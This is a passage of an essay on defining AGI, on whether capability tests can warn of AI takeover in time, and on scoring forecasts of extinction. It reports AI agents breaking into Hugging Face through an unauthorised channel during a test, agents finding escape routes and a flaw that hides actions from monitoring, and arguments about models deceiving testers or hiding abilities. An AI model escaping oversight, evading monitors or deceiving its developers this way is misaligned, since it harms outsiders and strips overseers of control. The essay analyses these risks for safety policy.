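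Another participant thought the difference between imitating general intelligence and having it mattered less than whether a system could get from one to the other. People make noisy, inconsistent decisions, but in mathematics they can check their work until they are as certain as they like. An imperfect AI might correct itself in the same way, or build a true general intelligence as a separate machine. In either case, a government that had ignored the AI because it was "only" an imitation would have made a terrible mistake.

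### Why a vague word stopped working

If generality has several parts, a machine can have some without the others, and people will disagree about whether to call it AGI. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2026 essay that this has already happened and that people should stop relying on the word.

She thinks vague words can be useful, as "love" and "justice" are. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and thinks the differences between them did no harm while all of them were far away. In the early 2000s, AI systems filtered spam or read postcodes, and "AGI" was a convenient way to refer to something much broader. It also seemed possible that AI would improve evenly, as a child does, and meet all the definitions at about the same time.

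Instead, AI turned out to have such uneven abilities that it meets some people's definitions of AGI and falls well short of others'. Serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least a decade away. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as November 2022, because the original ChatGPT was below human level in most ways but plainly general compared with earlier AI.

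The February announcement *AGI is Here* (2026), for example, credits Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 with reasoning, planning, pursuing goals and being flexible enough to attempt most human tasks. It admits that the models could not make a peanut butter sandwich, but blames the software and robots around them. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, finds that AI clearly doesn't meet one definition, which requires that people would prefer to hire an AI for almost any job. He also thinks some of the gaps are in the models' own skills. That last point is a disagreement about what the models can do, but the rest is mostly about how demanding the definition of AGI should be.

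Toner suggests that anyone who expects AGI to change everything should name the particular development that would do it. She gives four examples.

| Development | Why it would matter, according to Toner | How easily people could recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research with no human involvement | AI might improve itself very quickly | Fairly easily, with access to the company |
| AI as adaptable as people | Workers might permanently lose their jobs | With difficulty, since "adaptable" is nearly as vague as "general" |
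| Self-sufficient AI | AI could do without humans | In principle, by examining power, chips and robots |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral concern | People would have to treat it very differently | Nobody has an accepted test |

Dropping the word would let people decide separately for each purpose whether to focus on catastrophe or on what can be tested. They would still have to choose, because self-sufficiency matters mainly for its connection with catastrophe, while outsiders could check whether a company had automated its research. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, an online post recommending Toner's essay, adds that a specific prediction is easier to prove wrong, and notes that forecasters at the AI Futures Project have already replaced AGI with narrower milestones.

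### People who picture different machines

Some people put the risk of human extinction from AGI below 1% and others above 99%. A writer on an online forum suggested that one big reason for the gap is that people who are not worried tend to picture a tool, while the worried picture something like a new intelligent species. A tool such as a nuclear bomb can kill if somebody misuses it or makes a mistake, but an animal such as a tiger may hunt a person because it is hungry and can work out how to catch them.

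Suppose two people agree that an AI tool has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and an AI with its own goals has a 60% chance. If one uses "AGI" to mean the tool and the other uses it to mean the AI with its own goals, they will estimate the risk from AGI at 1% and 60%, and may argue for hours even though they agree about both machines.

The writer proposed asking people whether they would worry about an AI that had every human mental ability and acted on its own goals. The writer expected nearly everyone to say yes, and the discussion could then turn to whether anyone would build it. The question helps show where people disagree, but it won't resolve the whole disagreement. People who believe developers could give such an AI safe goals would still disagree with those who think this nearly impossible.

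The distinction between a tool and a species has also become harder to apply. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 worked towards goals over many steps, but few people would call them a new species.

### Reasons to keep the word

In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Gary Marcus replies that the meaning of AGI has been "reasonably clear" for a long time and that people have changed it for their own convenience. In May 2023 he defined it as any intelligence that is "flexible and general" and at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. Goertzel and Legg, who helped coin the term, both approved.

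Marcus also helped devise specific tests for a bet he offered Elon Musk. An AGI should be able to follow the plot and the characters' motives in a film or a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, and translate mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check.

He objects most to economic definitions. A company could replace every worker, one job at a time, with a separate narrow program, and none of the programs would be general. He adds that if $100 billion in profits were enough, the iPhone would have counted as AGI long ago. He also criticises people who redefine the term to fit whatever AI can already do, and people who write essays about AGI without defining it.

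Marcus is right that some definitions have moved far from the original idea. But Goertzel and Legg's approval shows only that they liked his definition. People who accept it can still disagree about whether a particular machine qualifies, because it leaves open how reliable an AI must be and whether one that understands novels but cannot cook is general enough. His tests would settle more disputes than his definition, because people could watch an AI try them.

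A more modest defence is that a word can be useful without a sharp boundary. One reader of *AGI is Here* passed on a comparison by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which friends climb a mountain into cloud. They may never agree on when they entered it, but they should still rope themselves together once they can't see. The word also distinguishes companies that want to build broadly capable machines from those that only make, say, image generators. These are good reasons to keep "AGI" in ordinary conversation, but they don't help someone who has to decide exactly when to start taking precautions.

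### Whether new words would last

Toner recommends "superintelligence" to people who want a single word for AI far beyond today's, because she thinks such AI is still distant enough for the word to be useful. One of her readers disagreed, having already seen people give it weak and misleading definitions. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* also calls the word too vague, because AI may soon be far better than people in fields where a computer can check the answers, but remain ordinary in others.

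The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) described the industry as moving away from AGI and towards "domain-specific" superintelligences, a contradiction under Bostrom's definition. If excelling in one domain were enough, a pocket calculator would be superintelligent because it excels at arithmetic. People can easily use the word this loosely because "super" can mean either vastly better, as in Superman, or merely better.

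The writer who proposed "overwhelming superintelligence" thought it futile to defend a simple term that other people have good reasons to use differently. The writer expected most AI researchers to be studying systems that are slightly superhuman in some respects soon, and to want a short name for them. The writer therefore chose a clumsy name, and advised others who want to protect a more specific idea to do the same. The writer's example was "meta-honesty", which Yudkowsky defined as being at least as honest as a very honest person and always being truthful about when one would lie. Most people who hear the word will think only of the second part, so the writer would have called it something like "Eliezer's code of honesty".

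One critic of this advice thought researchers should ignore how people on social media misuse words, but admitted that a private vocabulary can shut out newcomers with something to contribute. A clumsy name causes a similar problem, because a term nobody uses in conversation is unlikely to reach voters or politicians.

It may not offer much protection either. "Artificial general intelligence" was an awkward technical phrase that a few researchers chose in place of "Real AI", and some of the world's largest companies adopted it anyway. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About ‘AGI’?* raised the possibility that they would abandon it, but in September 2026 OpenAI's president was using it to promote GPT-6 Astra. Companies could stretch "self-sufficient AI" as well, though this would be harder because anyone could ask whether people were still repairing the power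 stations.

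## Whether a test can give warning before the danger arrives

People who want a checkable definition of AGI hope that tests can reveal a dangerous system while there is still time to act. Many of the people most worried about a catastrophe doubt that tests can do this. The two groups disagree about how much researchers can learn from weaker systems and whether anyone would act on the results. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real companies, which provided some evidence on both points.

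### The first critical try

Nobody can test an AI's ability to overthrow humanity by letting it try. If it succeeded, people would have no way to take back control, and the result would come too late to be useful. A bank, by contrast, can hire burglars to try to rob its vault, because they will return the money afterwards.

Yudkowsky bases much of his case on this problem. In a list of dangers on MIRI's website, he argues that people must succeed on the "first critical try" at running an AI with a dangerous level of intelligence. One example is an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. If such an AI's aims are wrong, he expects everyone to die. He thinks people could work out how to make it safe if they had a hundred years and could start again after every failure.

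Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems, which will not kill anyone if something goes wrong, but he doubts that the lessons will carry over. A more intelligent AI has options that a weaker one lacks, so some problems may appear only once the system is dangerous, and others may return after researchers thought they had fixed them.

One problem of superintelligence is that an AI might deceive its programmers by appearing better behaved than it is. Yudkowsky supposes that this problem appears about as early as the average problem of superintelligence. If so, about half of those problems would first appear in systems that might already be deceiving the people looking for them. Researchers could try to produce the later problems in a laboratory beforehand, but they would have to foresee all the important ones, reproduce them accurately, and find solutions that still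 worked on much stronger systems.

Most of this argument concerns what an AI would do, while the ability version of the catastrophe-based definition depends on what it could do. Abilities are easier to test safely. For instance, researchers can ask an AI to break into a copy of a company's network, which does no harm if it succeeds. But whether an AI could defeat humanity also depends on how well it would combine its abilities and how people would fight back, and a test on a copied network can't measure either. Any conclusion about whether an AI could take over must therefore be inferred from weaker systems or safer settings.

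### Why there may be no fire alarm

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that people should not wait for a sign of approaching AGI that everyone will accept. He based the argument on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

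Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so they try to appear calm and take each other's calmness as a sign that nothing is wrong. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, which is usually false. But an alarm lets people leave without embarrassment, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs, but no signal that would let people react without embarrassment.

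Even the people closest to a new technology can miss the signs that it is near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. A machine's latest success also nearly always has an innocent explanation, because the tasks that machines master first tend to be easier than people had thought, as chess was. Sceptics can explain a high score on any test of AGI the same way.

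Later events fit this fairly well. Yudkowsky wrote that some scientists would believe AGI was near only when an AI seemed smart in conversation. ChatGPT seemed smart to many people in 2022, but experts still disagreed about how near AGI was.

Katja Grace (2021), who studies the future of AI, doubts that even fires have alarms of this kind. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store were in its restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving.

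Grace thinks people usually escape danger because concern builds up gradually. For example, someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Concern about the ozone layer grew in a similar way. A few scientists investigated the danger, the US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1976 that the evidence strongly supported them, and several national bans on ozone-depleting chemicals followed. Grace agrees with Yudkowsky that fear of embarrassment makes people respond too slowly, but thinks a slow response is much better than none.

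She also points out that people build fire alarms. Long before a fire, someone can decide how much smoke should set off the alarm and what everybody should do when it rings, without looking frightened. Developers' thresholds for dangerous capabilities are an attempt to build an alarm for AI. A checkable definition of AGI could be another, if governments agreed beforehand what they would do when a system met it.

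Grace sees no reason to expect the authority that sets such an alarm to judge the danger better than anyone else. People would also have to respond to it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people leave buildings when they hear a fire alarm largely because they have practised since childhood, and no government has practised stopping an AI project.

### Whether weaker systems will fail first

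In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get things right on the first critical try, and that there may be no fire alarm. He expects people to keep disagreeing about the danger until AI poses a real risk of catastrophe every year. But he thinks Yudkowsky often goes from saying that people must succeed on the first critical try to a different claim, that they can learn nothing about safety from experiments and failures before it.

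Christiano expects AI to improve gradually. He argues that before anyone can build the AI Yudkowsky often describes, which invents microscopic machines and uses them to kill everyone at once, slightly weaker AIs will have either killed people in more ordinary ways or greatly sped up research, including safety research. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities for long while waiting for a chance to strike, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and this training works against any system that holds back.

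He also answers the argument about deception by saying that researchers can study deception in AI before it becomes dangerous. If they fail to solve it, they will probably lose regardless of what other problems exist. Solving it would stop the AI from hiding the other problems, so researchers could study those as well.

If Christiano is right that each model will be only a little more capable than the last, tests become much more informative. Researchers can compare what they predicted from testing the previous model with what that model did, then extrapolate a short way to the next one. A large jump between two models would make the earlier comparisons much less useful.

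But gradual improvement doesn't guarantee enough time. Christiano thinks AI could go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it completely within years, or possibly months. He also warns that companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without solving the safety problem, so ordinary business failures won't force them to solve it. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder for scientists. Researchers may have plenty of failures to learn from, even if their employers don't act on them.

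### The point of no return

A warning can arrive before a catastrophe and still be too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that the date that matters is not when AI takes control but the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. He describes three ways this could happen:

- A developer has a superhuman AI that it still keeps contained, but nobody knows how to make such an AI safe. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The AIs might take years to conquer the world, but nobody can stop them any more.
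- Many weak, specialised AIs spread through the economy and improve much faster than safety research does. They make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of powerful positions.
- AI is not very capable except at persuasion. Powerful factions use it so effectively that AI projects and governments can no longer be brought to take the risk seriously.

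A test for AI capable of takeover might help in the first of these cases, if someone ran it early enough. In the other two, people would lose the ability to respond before any AI could take over, so the test could correctly find that no AI was capable of takeover and still give no warning. Someone would also have to monitor politics and public debate. Kokotajlo adds that people may lose their influence gradually over several years, in which case there would be no single date to watch for.

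A useful test therefore has to give its result before the catastrophe becomes unavoidable, with enough time left to act. Suppose that an AI will seize control in 2035, and that nobody will be able to prevent this from the start of 2032 onward. A test that identifies the danger in 2033 gives two years' notice of the catastrophe but comes too late to prevent it. If governments would need eighteen months to agree on restrictions and enforce them, they need the result by the middle of 2030.

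This also affects when developers should test a model. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could come when a developer releases an advanced AI, when it finishes training the AI, or even years earlier because of weaker systems. A test just before release could therefore come too late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require companies to assess certain risks before they begin training a new frontier model.

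Earlier checks leave more time to respond, but they are less certain. Before training begins, there is no model to test, so assessors have to predict the planned model's abilities from smaller or older models. Yudkowsky argues that such predictions may fail when they matter most.

### Why economic growth may be a late sign

Some people would watch economic growth instead. Cotra defined "transformative AI" as software that would make the world economy's growth rate ten times as high if people used it wherever it was profitable. This kind of marker is attractive because statisticians already measure output. But Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the point of no return could easily come before growth speeds up.

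Economic transformation and catastrophe would both result from what AI can do, but they might depend on different abilities and take different amounts of time to follow once AI has them. To transform the economy, AI would have to be cheaper than the workers it replaced, and firms would have to design new products, test them and build factories. Meanwhile, a single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run could become the real power behind a political faction. A catastrophe might not require even that much influence. If the danger came from a faulty safety method, the AI would only have to persuade the authorities that the method worked, and many respected people would probably be saying so already.

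Suppose, again with invented dates, that AI able to do most jobs arrives in 2030 but takes eight years to spread through the economy. AI able to take control arrives in 2034 and takes two years to reach the point where humans can no longer oppose it. The point of no return would then come in 2036, two years before growth jumped, even though the AI able to do most jobs arrived first.

European colonialism shows that a group can gain enormous power over others without any unusual growth in the world economy. Kokotajlo points out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, and he thinks other peoples could by then do little to prevent European dominance. Growth in world output did not really accelerate until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison, and the 150-year gap cannot be used to predict how long the gap would be with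 AI.

He also accepts that AI might speed up economic growth before it could threaten anyone. If it did so years earlier, the growth figures would be a useful warning. They are worth watching, but ordinary growth does not show that AI is still safe.

### What a test result is worth

A test can come early enough and still mislead people. As an invented example, suppose researchers think there is a 5% chance that a new model is takeover-capable. Their test flags 90% of takeover-capable models (its catch rate) but also 20% of the others.

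Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be takeover-capable. The test would flag 45 of them and clear 5. It would also flag 190 of the 950 harmless models and clear the other 760. So about 0.7% of the cleared models (5 of 765) would be takeover-capable, compared with about 19% of the flagged models (45 of 235).

In general, if p is the chance before the test, c the catch rate and f the rate of false alarms, the chance that a cleared model is takeover-capable is

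p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The table shows what happens with worse tests, keeping p at 5% and f at 20%.

| Catch rate | Chance that a cleared model is takeover-capable | Chance that a flagged model is takeover-capable |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7% | 19% |
| 60% | 2.6% | 14% |
| 30% | 4.4% | 7% |

With the best of these tests, about four in five flagged models would be harmless. This would frustrate developers, but a 19% chance that a model could overthrow humanity is surely enough to justify holding it back. With the worst test, a pass lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only from 5% to 4.4%, so a company could truthfully announce that its model had passed while telling the public almost nothing about whether it was safe.

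Whether the test can give warning therefore depends on its catch rate, the share of takeover-capable models it flags, which nobody can measure directly. Researchers can estimate the rate of false alarms by running the test on old models that everyone agrees could not take over. To estimate the catch rate the same way, they would need models known to be takeover-capable. Nobody has such models, and building them would create the danger that the test is supposed to prevent.

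Researchers can measure how well their tests detect lesser abilities, such as breaking into a browser, because they can later check whether the results were right. They then have to assume that a test for the ability to take over would work about as well. Models can also behave differently when someone is testing them, which may lower the detection rate by an unknown amount.

The same result also becomes less reassuring as AI improves. If researchers thought a later model had a 50% chance of being takeover-capable, and the test with the 90% catch rate cleared it, the remaining chance would be about 11% instead of 0.7%. A developer who relied on the test because it had worked well for years might not notice that the risk had risen.

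### Whether tests predicted the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while the company was testing how well they could hack. About 1,200 agents communicated through a channel they were not supposed to have, and about 700 joined the attack, according to an investigation by METR that Sky News Arabia summarised. METR thought the agents' main aim was probably to understand how the test was scored. They harmed outsiders during a test that was supposed to keep them isolated, though they were not trying to take over anything larger.

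Earlier tests had predicted part of this. OpenAI had treated its models as highly capable of cyberattacks since February, so it knew they might be able to break into well-protected systems. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company did not create a test of how readily the models would do so without permission until after the attack.

In the new test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into the company's infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT. The agents in the attack had run without those protections. If OpenAI had tested only the version that customers use, it might have concluded that the behaviour hardly ever occurred.

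Some warnings also came from outside formal tests. The first known message between the agents dates from 12 May. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the unauthorised channel and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a security tool alerted staff to the activity, and they decided that the testing did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

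In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing, although the people in charge of the response did not know about the channel or understand its importance. By 8 July the agents were communicating again and had regained access to the internet. Three days later they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had programs that could monitor its models' reasoning as they worked, but did not use them on these tests. OpenAI believes the current version of these programs would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

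METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, investigated independently, but OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of the signs it missed in May and June.

The attack supports Christiano's expectation that weaker systems will fail first, in ways people can learn from. OpenAI learned a great deal from it, and nobody died. It also supports his worry about institutions, since the company had evidence of the behaviour more than six weeks before the attack and kept testing. The staff who looked at the June alert and carried on were a little like the students in the smoky room, though a simpler explanation is that the people who understood the danger were not those deciding whether to stop.

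### Whether the incidents worked as a warning

More incidents soon came to light. Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during tests, Axios reports. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that in one case, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

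Companies responded to these incidents by slowing down. OpenAI's August pause, partly a response to tests of GPT-6 Astra, is the clearest case of a test giving warning before a model had harmed anyone. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its systems before it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before the restart, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The flaws were of the same general kind that had allowed the July attack, but this time OpenAI was looking for them. Outside testers METR and Redwood also found a flaw that agents could have used to keep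 hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but neither organisation has verified this.

Yudkowsky predicted that, right up to the end, people would be afraid of looking foolish for saying AGI was close and acting on that belief. That fear was much weaker in 2026. Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* that Amodei warned a more capable group of agents could take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months. Altman told the United Nations Security Council that people might lose control of advanced AI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the incidents early warning shots. OpenAI used the same phrase about the attack by its own agents.

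But these incidents did not convince everyone, and Yudkowsky had claimed that no sign would. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objected that talk of agents "going rogue" treats software like a person and obscures more important issues. *OpenAI pauses training of latest AI models* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump thought the fears were overblown and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". All of them knew that the break-ins had happened, but they disagreed about what the break-ins meant.

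Grace's view that concern builds gradually fits these months better than a fire alarm or complete paralysis. Some companies acted before others, and they acted more than once. It is unclear whether this is fast enough. OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks, and the company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. The incidents were also unusually easy to learn from, because the agents left records and the victims could repair their systems. With an AI that was close to being able to take over, people might have only one such incident to learn from, or none.

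Anthropic's decision on 30 November came closer to acting on a warning alone. Mathur reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He wants other companies to slow down too, but by 1 December it was unclear whether any would.

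## What each definition does to forecasts

Someone who says there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 might mean software that passes a set of exams or software that could kill everyone. The probabilities of these two outcomes may be very different, and only the first forecast could be checked, by giving the software the exams.

### What a forecast question needs

To score a forecast, people need a date, written rules for deciding whether the answer was yes or no (resolution criteria), and a judge to apply them. For the question "Will an AI pass the bar exam by the end of 2030?", the rules would have to specify which exam, who marks it, and whether the AI may search the internet. A checkable definition of AGI provides most of what people need to score forecasts about when AGI will arrive.

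Catastrophe-based definitions are harder to use in forecasts. If AGI means AI that could cause a catastrophe, people in 2035 would have no agreed way to decide whether it existed. If the catastrophe has to happen, and it is human extinction, nobody would be left to judge the forecast. Cotra's self-sufficient AI is a better target for forecasters because a judge could at least inspect the power stations and chip factories.

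### Why extinction breaks the scoring

Forecasting tournaments often use a squared-error penalty. A forecaster who reports a probability q loses (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the true probability is p, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

The slope of this expression is 2(q − p), so the loss is smallest when q = p. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they believe.

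If the event is human extinction, nobody will be there to apply the penalty when it happens. The first term disappears, and the expected loss is

(1 − p)q².

The expected loss is smallest when the forecaster reports q = 0, whatever p is. Someone who believes the chance of extinction is 20% expects to lose 0.032 by saying so and nothing by reporting zero. Someone who believes it is 90% would also do best by reporting zero.

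Many forecasters would give an honest answer anyway, but their track records would still mislead people. Suppose the chance of extinction really is 5% a year, and one forecaster says so every year while another always says zero. Humanity has about a 60% chance of surviving ten years, and if it does, the second forecaster will have a perfect record and the first a slightly worse one. The first would score better only if extinction happened, and then no one would be left to see it.

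The problem is less obvious when a question counts extinction as one way of getting AGI. Suppose a forecaster expects one of three outcomes by the closing date:

- AGI arrives and people survive (40%).
- AI causes human extinction, which counts as AGI (20%).
- Neither happens (40%).

The true probability of a yes is 60%. But the forecaster loses points only if people survive, so the expected loss is

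0.4(1 − q)² + 0.4q²,

which is smallest at q = 50%. In general, if a is the chance of AGI with survival and e is the chance of extinction, the true answer is a + e but the best-scoring report is a/(1 − e). A reader who took the forecaster's 50% at face value would underestimate the chance of AGI because the forecaster thinks AI is dangerous.

A checkable definition can remove this distortion if the test comes early enough. Suppose that in every future that ends in extinction, an AI passes the test a year earlier. A judge could then declare the result before the disaster, and the best report would be 60% again. If the AI killed everyone before anybody had tested it, the best report would still be 50%.

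### The prize that counted extinction as AGI

In September 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who then worked there, supplied the probabilities that entrants had to move. He gave a 20% chance of AGI by the start of 2043 and 60% by the start of 2100. He also gave a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential because it lost control of AGI. An analysis that moved the 2043 probability below 10% or above 45%, for example, would earn $500,000.

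The fund's definition of AGI was mainly economic. The fund asked entrants to imagine a world in which, for any human job, some computer program could do it for $25 an hour or less. AI would count as AGI if it transformed the world about as profoundly as that. The fund added that causing extinction, or drastically limiting humanity's potential, "automatically counts", because such a disaster might not show up as rapid growth in economic statistics.

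A reader asked whether AGI would have arrived if somebody used AI to design a virus that wiped out humanity. A prize organizer said no, but added that it would probably count if the AI formed the intention and made and released the virus without human direction, even if it could not yet do all the work in the economy. The fund had therefore adopted something like the event version as an additional way to qualify as AGI, provided the AI acted on its own.

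This did not make the prize unworkable, because the fund was paying people to change its beliefs and would judge their work within months, without waiting to see whether humanity survived. But Beckstead described his probabilities as fair betting odds, meaning that he would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against each proposition. This is an odd way to describe a belief about extinction, since nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that it would happen.

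Counting extinction as AGI also changes how dangerous AGI appears, even when the forecaster's view of the future stays the same. With the invented figures above, AGI has a 60% chance of arriving and leads to extinction in a third of those cases. Suppose half of the extinctions come from AIs that could not do most human jobs. A purely economic definition would exclude those AIs, so AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving and would lead to extinction in a fifth of those cases.

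FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, and Beckstead later wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, another funder, ran a smaller contest with $225,000 in prizes. It asked about AGI by 2043 and about the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070, but described AGI as AI that people could quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks.

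### Bets paid in advance

One way to bet on extinction is for the person who doubts it to pay first, so that the other person can use the money before the predicted date. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

If we ignore interest, the person who receives the money should accept these terms only if they think extinction is more than 50% likely. But the bet is also a loan, and doubling $100 over 13 years means paying about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who would otherwise have to borrow at a higher rate could accept even if they thought extinction was impossible.

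This makes such bets nearly useless for measuring small risks. If someone thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction over ten years, the fair payment for that risk is about 0.1% a year. Ordinary differences between interest rates are much larger, and so is the chance that the borrower fails to repay. A prepaid bet can show that two people hold very different views, but not whether the risk is 0.1% or 2%.

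### Scoring forecasters against each other

Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed another method in 2021, called reciprocal scoring. The organisers reward each forecaster for predicting the median forecast of a separate group rather than the outcome. They can do this within weeks, even if the question is about the year 2100.

The method relies on each forecaster believing that the other group is well informed and trying to get the right answer. If so, a forecaster's best guess about the other group's median should be close to their best guess about the truth. But the rewards depend only on what other people say. If everyone privately thinks the risk is 10% and expects everyone else to say 1%, they will all do best by saying 1%.

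Forecasts also depend on which group makes them, and forecasters who study AI risk disagree widely. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute spent eight weeks trying to find out why.

### Nearer questions as indicators

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters" with excellent records on shorter-term questions, and the worried group were AI safety researchers and similar experts. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median worried participant gave 25%.

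The study counted the collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe only if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. Because no judge could confirm that, the participants looked for questions that somebody could answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100.

The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and had one-to-one video calls with members of the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 ideas. They made quick forecasts on 33 questions and spent about an hour each on four.

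For each question, participants estimated how likely a yes was and what they would then think about the risk of catastrophe. The researchers worked out the remaining figure from the rule

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C),

where U is the catastrophe by 2100 and C is a yes to the nearer question. For example, if someone gives the catastrophe a 20% chance, thinks a yes is 35% likely, and would then raise their estimate to 28%, they must lower it to about 15.7% after a no. Otherwise their estimates would not be consistent.

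The question that most reduced disagreement was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could acquire resources, plan how to copy themselves, and avoid being shut down in the real world. If the answer were yes, the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought a yes only 1% likely. If the answer were no, the median worried participant would lower theirs from 25% to 22.78%.

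By the researchers' measure, knowing the answer would reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. The gap would shrink mainly because a no would reassure the worried participant. A yes would widen it to about 30 points.

This was the best convergent question that a group of able people found in two months, so questions that resolve sooner seem a poor substitute for scoring forecasts about extinction. The sceptics' estimates were so low that they could not expect to raise them much without contradicting themselves. If someone puts the risk at 0.1%, the chance that they will ever raise it to 1% should be no more than one in ten. Things could also change in the seventy years between 2030 and 2100.

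People can also agree that the answer was yes and disagree about what it means. Some of the worried participants would become more worried if METR found these abilities, because dangerous AI would seem closer. Others would become less worried, because the tests would have caught the problem in time. A sceptic might expect most yes answers to come from models that barely met the written conditions and harmed nobody. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for instance, doesn't by itself show that OpenAI's agents could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

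By the end of the project, the median estimate was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried participants. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the growing response of governments and the public, rather than anything the sceptics had said. Rosenberg and colleagues think misunderstanding is probably not the main reason the two groups still disagreed, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

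The study also shows a difficulty with reciprocal scoring, which is that the best answer depends on whose median the forecaster is rewarded for predicting. An answer of 0.12% would have earned a perfect score for predicting the sceptics' final median, and 20% would have earned one for predicting the worried group's. Each group also said it would learn more from people it already trusted changing their minds than from almost anything else that might happen by 2030.

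Questions that resolve sooner better show who forecasts AI well. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more, but it is unclear how well accuracy about a mathematics contest predicts good judgement about extinction.

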